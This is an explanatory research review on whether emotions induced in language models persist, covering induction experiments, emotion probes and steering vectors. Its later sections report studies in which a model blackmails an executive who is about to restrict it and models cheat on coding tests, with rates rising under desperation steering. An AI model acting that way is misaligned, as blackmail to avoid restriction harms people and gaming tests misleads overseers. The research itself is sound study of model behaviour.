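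Psychologists also have tests that detect mood without asking people how they feel. People tend to recall more words that match their mood, and to complete word fragments in ways that match it. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) applies both tests to language models. For example, the fragment GRA_E could become GRAPE or GRAVE, and a model in a gloomy state should choose GRAVE more often.

### Four versions of each conversation

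Just before the test task, the experimenter changes what the model can read. For each version of this change, the experimenter needs two sets of conversations, one that began with the ghost story and one that began with the neutral text.

| Version | What the model can read during the test task | What a difference between the ghost-story and neutral sets would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Text kept | The text, the model's replies and the user's other messages | The story has an effect that lasts through the filler |
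| Text deleted, replies kept | The model's replies and the user's other messages | The model's own words can carry the effect |
| Text replaced by a summary | A short summary in place of all the earlier turns | A description of the event is enough to produce the effect |
| Everything deleted | Only the test task | Something has leaked, or the difference is due to chance |

In the summary version, either the experimenter or the model can write the summary. A flat sentence such as "the user shared a ghost story" tests whether a bare mention of the event is enough to affect later behaviour. A summary written by the model may also preserve some of the story's tone.

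With everything deleted, the two sets of conversations contain exactly the same text. An unsteered transformer must then assign the same probabilities to the next token in both, so this version checks the set-up. A repeatable difference would suggest that the software had put some of the deleted information back, for example through a file of notes. If the difference is small and unsystematic, it shows how much the results vary by chance.

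The comparisons can be written as differences. If D_c is the average wariness after the ghost story minus the average after the neutral text, in version c, then

D_c = mean(wariness | ghost story, c) − mean(wariness | neutral text, c)

As an invented example, suppose a judge rates wariness from 0 to 10, and D is 1.2 with the full text kept, 0.7 with only the replies kept, 0.2 with a summary and 0 with everything deleted. Then 0.5 of the 1.2 points would depend on the model still being able to read the story, while its replies alone could produce the other 0.7. A summary would preserve very little of the effect.

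Real results may be harder to attribute to either the story or the replies, because the two could carry much the same information and deleting either one would then change little. A fifth version that keeps the story and replaces the model's replies with a placeholder helps. The replies also differ in how directly they refer to the story. A title such as "The Footsteps Overhead" repeats part of it, whereas a pancake recipe should not. Keeping only the replies to the filler turns is therefore a stricter test of whether a mood has spread.

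Detecting small differences requires many conversations. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, then 100 conversations in each set give D a standard error of about 0.28, so a true difference of 0.5 could easily go undetected. With 400 conversations in each set, the standard error falls to 0.14.

The experimenter should paste each edited transcript into a new session so that the model recomputes its cache. The new session should not include any memory files or hidden reasoning from the original conversation. This is easier with open-weight models because the experimenter controls the whole token sequence.

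### Effects immediately after the text

In *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias*, Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023) began by giving twelve models a 21-item anxiety questionnaire designed for humans. Its items include "I feel agonized over my problems", with answers from "almost never" to "almost always". They then checked whether the answers stayed stable when they reordered the options or rephrased the items. Six models passed, including GPT-4 and Claude-1.

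GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the texts for the induction. For the anxious texts, they were asked to write roughly 100 words about something that made them anxious. For the neutral texts, they were asked for a fact they knew, and one of these texts was about the invention of the chocolate chip cookie. All six models scored higher on the questionnaire after the anxious texts than after the neutral ones. Compared with no text, the anxious texts raised the scores of four models. The other two, GPT-3 and Falcon-40b-instruct, already had high scores, and neither had been trained on human feedback.

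Coda-Forno and colleagues then looked for an effect on social bias. They asked questions that gave too little information to answer, such as whether a grandfather or his grandson was uncomfortable using a phone to book a cab. They counted an answer as biased if the model picked either person instead of saying that the answer was unknown. In a regression that controlled for the questionnaire scores, anxious texts raised the log-odds of a biased answer by 0.62 and neutral texts by 0.71, compared with no text. Both increases roughly double the odds, and the difference between them was not significant.

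Most of the increase in bias after anxiety-inducing texts also occurred after neutral texts. Without the neutral texts, the experiment would have appeared to show that anxiety doubles the odds of bias. A neutral text that confidently states a fact may encourage the model to give a definite answer when it should say that it doesn't know. There was still some evidence for a link with anxiety, because texts that produced higher anxiety scores also produced somewhat more bias. This held in four of the six models, but not in GPT-4 or Claude-1. OpenAI had acknowledged that the bias questions were accidentally included in GPT-4's training data.

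Ben-Zion and colleagues found larger changes in questionnaire scores. They gave GPT-4 a 20-item questionnaire on current anxiety, scored from 20 to 80. The average score was 30.8 with no added text, which would count as little or no anxiety in a person. After the traumatic narratives, it was 67.8, well into the high range. The average for each narrative ranged from 61.6 for one about a car accident to 77.2 for one about a military experience.

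They then placed a relaxation exercise after each narrative, and the average fell to 44.4, reversing 23.4 of the 37 points that the narratives had added. The narrative was still in the context window, word for word, so the score did not depend only on whether the text was present. Dilution alone does not explain the fall, because the score fell less when the second text was an equally long extract from a vacuum cleaner manual than it did after any of the relaxation exercises.

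Neither experiment measured how long an effect lasts, because each questionnaire item or bias question came directly after the text. Ben-Zion and colleagues sent every item to GPT-4 as a separate request, preceded by the full narrative. The induction was therefore repeated for each of the twenty items, and any effect had to last for only one answer. When it announced the results, the University of Zurich said it was not yet known how the effect would develop in longer conversations.

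### A hundred choices after an angry scene

In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) induced an emotion once and then measured a long series of choices. They used the Iowa Gambling Task, in which a player draws from four decks and must learn which are worth choosing. Two decks pay $100 a draw but lose money over time because of large penalties. The other two pay only $50 a draw but make money over time. The score is the number of draws from the good decks minus the number from the bad ones, so random play averages zero.

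Each game lasted 100 rounds, and each configuration had 18 runs with different random seeds. The main experiments used four models with 4 to 20 billion parameters. Each model ran in three kinds of agent (software that lets a model act repeatedly on the results of its earlier choices). The Query agent gave the model a list of past outcomes, the ReAct agent had it reason briefly before each choice, and the Reflexion agent had it keep and revise short notes on strategy.

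Before the game, the model generated a scene of about 100 words meant to evoke an emotion, such as anger, without naming it. In one scene, an employer sarcastically dismissed a hard-working friend. The software then inserted the scene into the conversation as the model's own answer to the question "How are you feeling right now?"

On average, the emotions made no significant difference to the choices. With GPT-oss-20b and the Reflexion agent, for example, the average score over the first 40 rounds was 7.67 without an emotional scene and 7.56 after an angry one. For anger, Ho and colleagues report four measures for each combination of model and agent. Of the resulting 48 comparisons with neutral runs, two were significant, about as many as chance would produce at the usual 5 per cent threshold. Mood does affect how people play. In the study on which Ho and colleagues based theirs, happy people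 improved sharply in the early rounds.

They did find some narrower effects of anger:

- With the Query agent, Qwen2.5-7B settled on one deck about 11 rounds earlier after an angry scene. GPT-oss-20b took longer to settle.
- Both Qwen models tried fewer decks in the first ten rounds with that agent.
- With the Reflexion agent, GPT-oss-20b recovered less well from a bad first 20 rounds after an angry scene.

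The differences in early exploration did not reliably lead to better or worse play later. Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-oss-20b also showed opposite results, which are hard to explain by a single mood that makes every model more impulsive.

The angry scene remained in the conversation throughout the game, so emotional text can stay in context without having a lasting effect on choices. This counts against the idea that a transformer meets the persistence criterion simply by keeping text in its window. The model also has to use the text. In this game, the accumulating records of wins and losses were far more useful than the scene for deciding what to draw next.

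The result is weaker evidence that none of the moods affected the choices. With 18 pairs of runs, a test can reliably detect only a large effect, of roughly 0.7 standard deviations or more. Llama-3.1-8B played worse in all twelve anger comparisons, although none of the differences was significant. With the Reflexion agent, its profit fell from about 33 per cent of the starting sum to 13 per cent. A larger experiment might find that anger has a real effect on this model.

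The scenes may also have failed to induce anger. Ho and colleagues checked the induction by having models rate the scenes for pleasantness and intensity, and human readers identified the intended emotion about 95 per cent of the time. But the rating prompt asked about the emotion expressed in the text and explicitly excluded the rater's own. These checks show that the scenes were recognisably angry, but not that the model was in an anger-like state when the game began. Measuring the model's activations could help, since *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) detected traces of a user's emotion well into a model's reply.

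### Distress that builds over several turns

A model's own replies can strengthen an emotional tone as a conversation goes on. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave models tasks and rejected every answer. Some tasks were number puzzles with no solution, such as making 156 from 4, 6, 25 and 100 without passing through 150. In the longest conversations, the user replied seven times with messages such as "No, that's not right."

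Claude Sonnet 4 rated the strongest negative emotion in each response from 0 to 10. For Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, the average rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. More than 70 per cent of its eight-turn conversations reached at least 5, the threshold for high frustration. Some responses broke down into capital letters and rows of crying emojis. Responses from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash were also heavily self-critical but stayed coherent. For the models outside the Gemma and Gemini families, fewer than 1 per cent of these conversations reached 5.

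The increase could come from the rejections, from the model reading its own replies, or simply from working on a hopeless puzzle for a long time. Soligo and colleagues changed one part of the conversation at a time:

- When the user wrote "Continue" or "Okay" in place of the rejections, frustration on the puzzles stayed flat at about 1.7. Being stuck for several turns was therefore not enough.
- When a placeholder replaced the model's earlier replies, average frustration on the puzzles rose only from 1.7 to 3.4. By the fifth turn, about 14 per cent of responses showed high frustration, compared with about 80 per cent in the full conversation.
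- When the whole history appeared inside a single user message, frustration reached 5.7 by the eighth turn, about as high as in a normal conversation. The content mattered, and the chat format did not.

The placeholder version, which replaced the model's earlier replies, comes closest here to removing what carries an emotional effect. Those replies evidently added a great deal to the frustration that the rejections caused. But they also contained the failed attempts, so the placeholder removed evidence of failure along with the emotional language. Replacing each reply with a calm version that made the same mistakes would separate their effects.

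The user rejected the model's answer on every turn, so the experiment does not show that the frustration outlasts its cause. To test persistence, the user would have to stop rejecting the answers and ask for something else, such as the job advice. Most of the ratings measured emotional language in replies about the task. A few signs pointed to a change in behaviour, such as Gemini Flash announcing that it would not respond to further messages saying "Wrong" or "Incorrect".

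Another of their experiments tested recovery. They cut the last 200 tokens from extremely frustrated responses, paraphrased the rest and had several models continue it. No model consistently calmed down, including a version of Gemma that they had trained on pairs of calmer and more frustrated replies. That version almost never became highly frustrated in the standard conversations, but 38 per cent of its continuations were highly frustrated. This suggests that distressed text can draw a model into distress even if the model would not have written that text.

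Unemotional behaviour also carries over from one turn to the next. According to *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026), models' final answers usually stayed close to their previous responses, whether those responses were sound or misleading. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) found carry-over in several kinds of behaviour, most strongly in refusals. A model that keeps complaining may therefore only be continuing a pattern. The experimenter can measure this general tendency with an inducing text in a distinctive but unemotional style, such as legal prose. If the legal style lasts through the filler as long as the gloom does, the gloom's persistence needs no explanation specific to emotion.

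A brief search found no 2026 studies that delete the inducing text and then give the model an unrelated task. Ho and colleagues suggest that future work remove or weaken the emotional text partway through a game. There seem to be no measured values yet to replace the invented figures for the job advice, though a wider search might find some.

### Other explanations for a change

A questionnaire can produce a high anxiety score even if the model has no anxiety-like state. In Ben-Zion and colleagues' experiment, both the narratives and questionnaire items such as "I am tense" used the first person. A model trained to continue text is likely to treat both as coming from the same speaker, so after a narrative about a car crash it gives the answers a tense person would give. Rewriting the narratives in the third person would help to test this. If the scores fell most of the way back to baseline,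 the original answers probably described the narrator. Ben-Zion and colleagues use "state anxiety" only as a metaphor for GPT-4's answers.

A model can also fill out a role with very little prompting. *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025) put therapy-style questions to Gemini, which described its training as a childhood with "Strict Parents" and said it had learned to fear the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. No prompt had called Gemini anxious or traumatised, but a therapist's questions about the past invite a story of early hardship, and a capable model can write one. Low scores are no more reliable, because many models have learned to say that they have no emotions.

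A related problem is that the model may be obeying an instruction. In *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, GPT-4 wrote more negative messages and far fewer positive ones when told to mimic anxiety than when told to mimic a non-anxious state. This would count as a successful mood induction if tone were the measure. An inducing text can give such an instruction indirectly, because a model that has just read, as its own words, that it is furious may take this as a character to play.

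It is safer to give the text an ordinary purpose, such as a user's request for a ghost story title, and never to mention the model's feelings. The experimenter can also add conversations in which the user tells the model to act frightened. If the ghost story and this instruction change the model's advice in similar ways, obedience is still a plausible explanation. A pattern that differs from how the model acts when told to be frightened would be more interesting, especially if it also appeared in tasks such as completing word fragments.

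The subject of the text can also affect later behaviour, separately from its emotion. A story about a dark house might make a model warier of a job in another city because moving means finding a house. The experimenter can separate subject from emotion by using a frightening story and a funny story about the same house, and a frightening story about something else, such as a storm at sea. A fear-like mood should make the model warier after both frightening stories but not after the funny one.

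Results may not transfer from one model to another. Ben-Zion and colleagues tested a 2023 version of GPT-4, and the models that played the gambling game were small. Even models of similar ability can differ greatly, as Gemma did from the other families. A little training can also change a single model. Training Gemma on only 280 pairs of replies produced the calmer version and reduced the share of highly frustrated responses from 35 per cent to 0.3 per cent.

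## Look for the state inside the model with probes

If a model makes the same choices after an angry scene as after a neutral one, the scene may never have produced an anger-like state, or the state may have faded before the choices began. Behaviour alone cannot show which happened. A probe can help because it reads a property, such as an emotion, from the model's activations, the numbers the model computes at each token. An experimenter can apply the probe at every token of a conversation to see where fear or anger rises and how long it lasts.

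Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) took such readings from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They ran the fear and desperation experiments that Luo Lab summarised.

### How to extract an emotion vector

An emotion vector is a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to an emotion concept. Sofroniew and colleagues began with 171 emotion words, including "calm", "vindictive" and "grief-stricken". For each word, they had Claude write about 1,200 one-paragraph stories, twelve on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence. They told Claude not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so it had to convey the emotion through behaviour, body language, dialogue and circumstances.

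The model then read the stories while software recorded its residual stream. Three steps turn these recordings into a vector:

1. For each story, average the residual-stream vectors from the 50th token onward, since the emotion should be apparent by then.
2. Average the results for all stories about one emotion, and subtract the average across all emotions. This removes whatever the stories share, such as being short pieces of fiction.
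3. Remove the directions along which activations vary most when the model reads emotionally neutral dialogues.

If μ_e is the average for emotion e and μ is the average across all 171, then

d_e = μ_e − μ

v_e = d_e − Σ_k (d_e·u_k)·u_k

Here the u_k are the main directions of variation in the neutral dialogues, called principal components. Sofroniew and colleagues removed enough of them to account for half the variance. In an invented example with only two numbers per vector, the fear stories average (5, 4) and all the stories together average (2, 2), so the difference is (3, 2). If neutral text varies mainly in the second number, perhaps because that number changes with sentence length, the third step leaves (3, 0) as the fear vector.

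The reading at token i is the extent to which the residual-stream vector r_i points along the emotion vector:

reading_i = r_i·v_e / |v_e|

Most of the published readings come from a layer about two-thirds of the way up the stack.

The vectors passed several checks. In a large collection of unrelated documents, each was most active on text that illustrated its emotion. They were also active on text describing situations that implied an emotion without naming it, such as a user with no savings and an eviction notice. The main axis along which the vectors differ correlates with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is (r = 0.81), and the second correlates with ratings of how intense it is (r = 0.66).

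Other researchers have found much the same arrangement in open-weight models. Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, repeated the procedure on six versions of Google's Gemma 2. In all six, the main axis correlated with pleasantness at between 0.71 and 0.78. *Gemotions*, an informal replication on a 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, also found a pleasantness axis at every layer it examined, although its second axis did not match intensity well.

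These replications support the method, but they measure how emotions are arranged relative to one another, not how long a reading lasts. A model can have a sensible arrangement without a lasting state, or even much computation. Hollowell built a second set of vectors from the models' token-embedding tables, which hold the fixed vector each token starts with before any layer runs. The positions of these vectors still correlated with human ratings of pleasantness at about 0.5, so some of the structure is already in the token embeddings.

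The replications make it easier for outsiders to test whether a state persists. Hollowell released the vectors and code, and an experimenter with an open model can delete text or force the model to continue with chosen words.

### Whose emotion the reading follows

The vectors were derived from stories about invented characters, so a high fear reading may reflect the fear of anyone in the text. Sofroniew and colleagues found that readings on a user's message mostly followed the user's apparent emotion, and readings on the reply followed the emotion of the Assistant, the character that Claude plays. In one conversation, the "calm" vector barely activated on a user's frantic, excited message but did activate on the measured reply.

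They then had a model write dialogues in which the two speakers felt different emotions, and extracted one set of vectors for the current speaker's emotion and another for the other speaker's. The two sets were nearly perpendicular, so a reading on one gives little information about the other. Neither set was specific to the Assistant. The vectors for the current speaker were much the same whether that speaker was the user, the Assistant or someone labelled "Person 1".

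This complicates the search for a mood. If the fear reading is high while the model processes the ghost story, it probably reflects the fear of the character on the stairs. To be evidence of a mood, the reading has to be high later, when the Assistant is giving advice about the job.

Readings can also drop quickly. In one coding task with tests that no honest solution could pass, the desperation reading rose as attempts failed and fell when a cheat passed the tests. It partly rose again while the model checked the cheat, then fell. In another scenario, the Assistant decided to blackmail an executive who was about to restrict it. The desperation reading was high while it planned this but dropped when it then answered an email from the chief executive praising its work, even though the emails that had prompted the blackmail were still in the conversation.

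A person in that position would probably still be agitated while answering the friendly email. But these are individual transcripts, and the text changed along with the probe reading, so we cannot tell from them whether a smaller trace of desperation remained.

### What reaches later words

A better test of carry-over changes one early word and keeps everything after it the same. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote two versions of a message in which a user who has been married for ten years says things have been really "hard" or really "good" lately. Both versions continue with the same fifteen-word sentence about a big anniversary party with friends and live music, then end with the same question asking what to do.

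In the early layers, the "happy" reading on the party sentence was almost the same in both versions. In the late layers, the readings differed most at "throwing", near the start of the sentence, and slightly through the rest of it. The difference became large again at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply.

Because the party words were identical, the difference can only have come from the changed word, which later positions reached through attention. This meets part of the persistence criterion over a short distance, since the emotional tone outlasted the word that set it and affected how the model processed words with no such tone of their own. However, the party text is about the same marriage, and a helpful answer depends on how the marriage is going. The experiment would test mood more directly if the identical text were about something unrelated, such as a spreadsheet.

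The reading for an emotion can also return later in a text. In sixteen short texts, two people felt different emotions, and a later sentence mentioned both people again. When a word such as "her" referred back to a calm friend, the reading for calm was low in the early layers and rose in later ones. The reading for the other person's emotion stayed low. The model had evidently stored which person felt which emotion, and it retrieved the right one when the text mentioned that person again.

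This looks more like consulting a record than being in a mood. Someone anxious about a sick relative may be tense all afternoon, even when nobody mentions the relative, but in these texts the probe's reading rose in response to a mention.

Probe readings at the colon before the reply offer a way to measure something closer to a mood in the Assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues used eight prompts for which they expected the reply to carry a different emotion from the user's. In one, the user had put all their retirement savings into a new cryptocurrency. The researchers compared the average readings over the first 20 tokens of the model's reply with the readings at the colon and at the user's final punctuation mark. The colon readings correlated with those in the reply at r = 0.87 (about 76 per cent of the variance), and the punctuation readings at r = 0.59 (about 35 per cent).

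So by the time the model reaches the colon, the emotional tone of the next few words is largely settled. The result comes from eight prompts and 20 tokens, too short a stretch to count as a lasting state. But every reply in a conversation follows a colon or similar marker, so an experimenter could record the fear reading there before the title, the pancake recipe and the job advice, and compare it with the reading in conversations that began with the neutral text. If the filler replies are identical in both sets, a higher reading before the job advice would show that the ghost story was still affecting the model's preparation for an unrelated answer.

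The neutral comparison is essential because a model also has a usual tone. Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude before and after the training that turned it into an assistant. At the colon, this training raised the readings for "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy", and lowered those for "playful" and "enthusiastic". The changes were very similar for neutral and emotionally difficult prompts (r = 0.90). In a person, we might call this temperament. A gloomy reading before the job advice could therefore be the model's usual reading.

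### The search for a constantly active state

None of these results showed a signal that stays high for as long as a character's mood lasts. The extraction method should have favoured such a signal, since it averages over every token from the 50th onward. Yet even on the stories used to build the vectors, readings were generally highest where the text expressed or implied the emotion.

Sofroniew and colleagues therefore looked directly for a constant signal. They wanted a probe that would identify a speaker's emotional state at every token, even when the emotion had no bearing on what the speaker was saying. They generated dialogues, each with a preamble that described a character's emotional state. Five conditions varied how that state related to what the character said.

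They combined the transcripts, recorded the activations on that character's turns, and trained a logistic regression classifier to choose among 15 emotions. The classifier scores each emotion with a learned weighted sum of the activations and picks the one with the highest score. They held out a tenth of the data for testing.

| What the character did with the emotion | Accuracy (chance = 0.067) |
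|---|---|
| Showed it naturally | 0.713 |
| Hid it | 0.760 |
| Did not express it while on a neutral topic | 0.386 |
| Did not express it while writing a story | 0.760 |
| Did not express it while talking about other people | 0.826 |

The neutral-topic condition is closest to giving job advice after a ghost story, because the character has an emotion but talks about something else. In that condition, the probe was right nearly six times as often as chance, but only about half as often as in the other conditions. Taken alone, the table would suggest that the model represents a character's emotion continuously, though more weakly when the conversation is about a neutral topic.

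The probe then failed when Sofroniew and colleagues ran it over a large set of ordinary documents. Its readings were very low overall, and the passages with the highest readings had little recognisable emotional content. They concluded that the probe had probably learned peculiarities of the training dialogues. The test dialogues came from the same prompts, so they would have shared those peculiarities. For example, if characters described as resentful tended to give shorter answers, the probe could have learned to recognise short answers and still scored well on the test dialogues.

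The new probe's failure on natural documents matters because a real emotion signal should appear outside the material used to find it. The ordinary emotion vectors passed the same check. The check showed only that the probe's high readings did not pick out emotional text. It could not show whether the probe correctly identified moods that speakers never expressed, because the natural documents had no preambles stating each speaker's mood. A stricter test would use new dialogues by human writers who know the character's mood and never mention it.

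Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that any constantly active state for a particular character is probably either nonlinear or implicit in the stored keys and values, from which attention can recall it when needed. They suggest that an Assistant that seems worried throughout a conversation may be activating similar emotion concepts afresh at each step. This would be a retrieved state, which the model computes at each token from stored context rather than keeping continuously active.

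They do not claim to have shown that continuous states are absent. Each probe looks for a single direction, and a model could encode an emotion in some other way. Suppose two numbers in the residual stream are both high or both low when a character is afraid, and one is high and the other low when the character is calm. Each number has the same average in both cases, so a weighted sum cannot separate fear from calm, although a slightly more complex probe could. They also cannot rule out representations specific to the Assistant, which stories about invented people might not reveal.

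The search did find vectors that an experimenter could mistake for a hidden mood. The researchers extracted them from a related set of dialogues in which a character had one emotion and displayed another, such as a worker who was desperate after losing a promotion but stayed calm in front of a colleague. They expected that vectors for the concealed emotion might reveal an inner state, but the vectors activated when someone denied or played down an emotion that the situation implied, as in "I am not angry".

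They call these emotion deflection vectors. When users complained about the Assistant, the anger deflection reading rose on its calm replies while the ordinary anger reading did not. Steering a model along a deflection vector typically made a character deny the emotion, which fits a representation of how people talk when they avoid showing anger. The rise in the anger deflection reading is therefore not evidence of suppressed anger, just as a high fear deflection reading on composed job advice would not be evidence of concealed fear.

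### A user's emotion hundreds of tokens later

*Decoding Emotion in the Deep* appears to contradict the finding that emotion readings are local. Zhang and Zhong trained probes on two small open models, Qwen3-4B and LLaMA 3.2-3B, and could still detect the emotion of a user's message hundreds of tokens into the reply.

Zhang and Zhong used about 400,000 short texts in the style of Reddit posts. A larger model had labelled each text with one of six emotions or as neutral. The small models wrote replies of up to 512 tokens. The probe predicted the emotion of the original text from the model's activations at one token of the reply and the number of tokens since the reply began. Zhang and Zhong trained the probe on randomly chosen positions and tested it from the start of the reply to the 400th token.

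Probe accuracy fell as the reply went on. Anger and fear remained detectable longest. Joy, surprise and disgust faded much sooner, even though the models represented disgust and anger very similarly.

The probe's task was to name the user's emotion, so a correct answer of "anger" does not mean that the model was in an anger-like state. When a larger model classified the replies by emotion, it labelled only 18 per cent of Qwen's replies to angry messages as angry, and 16 per cent of LLaMA's. It labelled 81 per cent of Qwen's replies to joyful messages as joyful. Yet the signal for anger lasted longest, while the signal for joy faded early.

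Zhang and Zhong offer a likely reason. An assistant trained to be professional responds to anger or fear with a sustained calming, explanatory or sympathetic tone, but acknowledges good news only briefly. If so, the probe may be detecting the tone of the reply. By the 300th token, the model has written 299 tokens of patient reassurance. Someone reading only those tokens might guess that the user was upset, and a good probe could detect it from them too.

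A probe could also infer the emotion from the subject of the reply. Angry posts may often be about landlords or employers, so the probe could learn that replies about tenancy law usually follow anger. For the dataset, Zhang and Zhong had a model rewrite many neutral posts to add an emotion while preserving the facts. An experimenter could keep the subject the same by training and testing the probe on pairs of neutral posts and their angry rewrites.

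Controlling for tone requires identical continuations. The experimenter takes an angry post and a neutral post of the same length, and lets the model reply to each. Then the experimenter puts each reply after each post and has the model process all four combinations without writing anything new. Here are some invented anger readings at the 200th token of the reply:

| Text before the reply | Reply written for the angry post | Reply written for the neutral post |
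|---|---|---|
| Angry post | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Neutral post | 0.52 | 0.05 |

The probe's reading shifts by 0.45 or 0.47 when only the reply changes, but by just 0.08 or 0.10 when only the post changes. In this example, most of what the probe detects would come from the words of the reply, and a small part from the original post.

If the post made no difference, the signal could still matter. A calming tone that continues because the model keeps reading its own replies is a kind of persistence, and behaviour in the previous section's experiments also depended partly on that rereading. But the persistence would be in the text, and the probe would add little to what we could learn by reading the reply. If the signal differed between the two posts even when the replies were identical, the probe would show something that the reply does not.

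Even that difference might only record that the user was angry. The separate vectors for the present speaker and the other speaker could help test this. If the angry post raised only the other speaker's anger reading, the model would be tracking the user's anger. If it raised the Assistant's own reading during an identical, unemotional reply, the case for an affect-like state in the Assistant would be stronger.

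### Emotion while a model reads a story

Stories let researchers track how readings change over a longer text. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B short synthetic stories and asked after every sentence how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening or disgusting the story was, from 0 to 10. Each rating was an average of the possible answers, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. If the model gave a 60 per cent chance to 7 and a 40 per cent chance to 8, the rating would be 7.4.

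The ratings followed the plots. In one story, happiness dropped when the hero fell into a hole, sadness rose when he found a group of frightened creatures trapped further down, and both reversed when he rescued them.

Bigelow and colleagues then ran the stories again without asking the model anything. They recorded the activations at the end of each sentence and trained linear probes to predict the ratings. On stories held out from training, the typical error was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. So the model had computed something close to its emotional assessment of the story without a prompt to do so.

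This result is compatible with the local readings in Claude, because the two probes measure different things. The vectors from Claude mostly track the emotion that matters for the next few words. The Llama probes predict a judgement of the whole story "thus far", as Goodfire's *Meandering on Manifolds*, a plain-language account of the work, puts it. Such a judgement has to take account of earlier events even when the latest sentence is about something else.

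The probes also measure a judgement about a text. Bigelow and colleagues note that their ratings apply to the whole story, not to any character in it, and the model was not acting as an assistant with choices to make. The probes could rate a ghost story as frightening at every sentence even if the story had no effect on the job advice the model gave later.

The method could be used to test persistence. After the frightening events, an experimenter could add twenty plain sentences, such as a description of a railway timetable, and record the fear reading after each one. In control runs, the same sentences would follow a dull story. The shape of the decline would help distinguish a leaky integrator, which loses a fixed fraction at each step, from dilution by new text, which slows down as the text grows longer. The experimenter would then repeat the run with the frightening events deleted, to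 see whether anything in the later sentences could sustain the reading without them.

### A claim of emotional inertia

Emotional inertia is psychologists' term for the tendency of emotional states to persist and influence later ones. *SCoPE* (2026), a paper on recognising emotions in conversation, summarises research showing that people's past emotions predict their later ones, and that emotions decay towards a baseline at rates that vary between people and situations.

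*The Spite Doesn't Vanish*, an unreviewed preprint, claims to have found such inertia in language models. According to its abstract, telling a model to calm down does not return its activations to baseline and often moves them further away. A model may also write that it is approaching a problem calmly while its activations are still away from baseline.

Distance from a baseline is hard to interpret, because any added instruction changes the text and therefore the activations. Suppose the baseline activations are at (0, 0), an angry prompt moves them to (3, 0), and an instruction to calm down then moves them to (1, 3). The distance from the baseline rises from 3 to about 3.2. But if the first number represents anger, anger has fallen by two-thirds, and the change in the second number reflects the new instruction.

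To separate lingering anger from the effect of extra text, an experimenter would measure movement along an anger vector instead of overall distance. They would also give the instruction to calm down after a neutral prompt in some runs, and an unrelated instruction of equal length after the angry prompt in others. The abstract mentions a model without training on human feedback and a very small model as checks, but these test whether the result depends on that training or on size, and neither would separate the two effects. The preprint's ratios should not count as measurements of inertia without the neutral-prompt and unrelated-instruction comparisons.

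Activations can also be slow to change for reasons unrelated to emotion. *Old Habits Die Hard* measured how similar a model's hidden representations stayed from one step of a conversation to the next. This similarity correlated strongly with how consistently the model kept to the same kind of behaviour. A persistent anger reading therefore needs the same comparison with legal prose as gloomy behaviour does, this time using a vector for legal style.

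## Switch a steering vector on, then off

Suppose a probe shows a high fear reading just before the model gives wary job advice. The fear representation may have caused the wariness, or something else in the text may have caused both. An experimenter can find out by changing the representation directly. Steering does this by adding a vector to the residual stream while the model runs:

h ← h + α·v

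Here h is the residual-stream vector at one layer and token position, v is an emotion vector averaged from stories about that emotion, and α is the steering strength. A negative α weakens the emotion.

Steering is useful for testing persistence because the experimenter can stop it at any token. Any effect that remains afterwards comes through the model's stored activations and the text it wrote during steering.

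### Layer, strength and token positions

Steering an emotion vector may not strongly affect behaviour, even at a layer where a probe can read the emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues found that probe readings for "blissful" and "hostile" predicted Claude's preferences about equally well at every layer they examined, but steering with the same vectors had a strong effect only in the middle layers.

Steering strengths are hard to compare across papers because the units differ. Sofroniew and colleagues express α as a fraction of the average length of the residual-stream vector h, so α = 0.05 means the added vector is one-twentieth as long as a typical h. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, used α = 8 but multiplied it by the root mean square of the numbers in h, which equals the length of h divided by √d, where d is how many numbers h contains. Llama-3.2-3B, their main model,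 has d = 3,072, so each added vector was about 8/55, or 0.14, of the length of h. They applied it at ten layers.

The experimenter also chooses whether to apply the vector to every token, one turn, or a few words. This choice largely determines whether the experiment can provide evidence about persistence.

### Why constant steering does not show persistence

In their blackmail test, Sofroniew and colleagues steered an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout the task. In one scenario, the unsteered model blackmailed an executive in 22 per cent of runs. That rose to 72 per cent with the desperation vector at a strength of 0.05 and fell to zero with the calm vector at the same strength. In coding tasks that no honest solution could pass, the rate of cheating rose from about 5 per cent with the desperation vector at −0.1 to about 70 per cent at +0.1.

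These large effects show that the vectors influence behaviour. The experimenters applied the vectors for the whole task, so the results cannot show how long the influence lasts after steering stops.

In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) built a vector that makes a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, less likely to recheck its work in mathematical reasoning, and added it at the paragraph breaks. Without steering, between 39 and 47 per cent of paragraphs from the sixth to the fiftieth began with a doubt marker such as "Wait". With steering, at most 0.5 per cent did. Someone who saw only the text might have concluded that a confident mood had lasted for fifty paragraphs, when in fact the vector was being added repeatedly.

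Vitenko then checked how much of the vector's effect carried over between breaks, using 789 answers to harder questions. He ran each answer through the model twice with the same tokens, once with the vector at the breaks and once without it. For tokens that came right after a break, the median ratio between the two probabilities was 793. The vector could affect the other tokens only through the cache, and their median ratio was 1.00, with 99.1 per cent of ratios between 0.8 and 1.2. The apparent confidence therefore lasted because the software kept reapplying the vector at each break.

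### Steering the options in a choice

One experiment by Sofroniew and colleagues did separate the steered tokens from the token where they measured the effect. They wrote 64 activities, ranging from "be trusted with something important to someone" to helping to defraud elderly people, and asked Claude to choose between the activities in all 4,032 ordered pairs. They used the choices to calculate an Elo score, a rating used in chess, for each activity.

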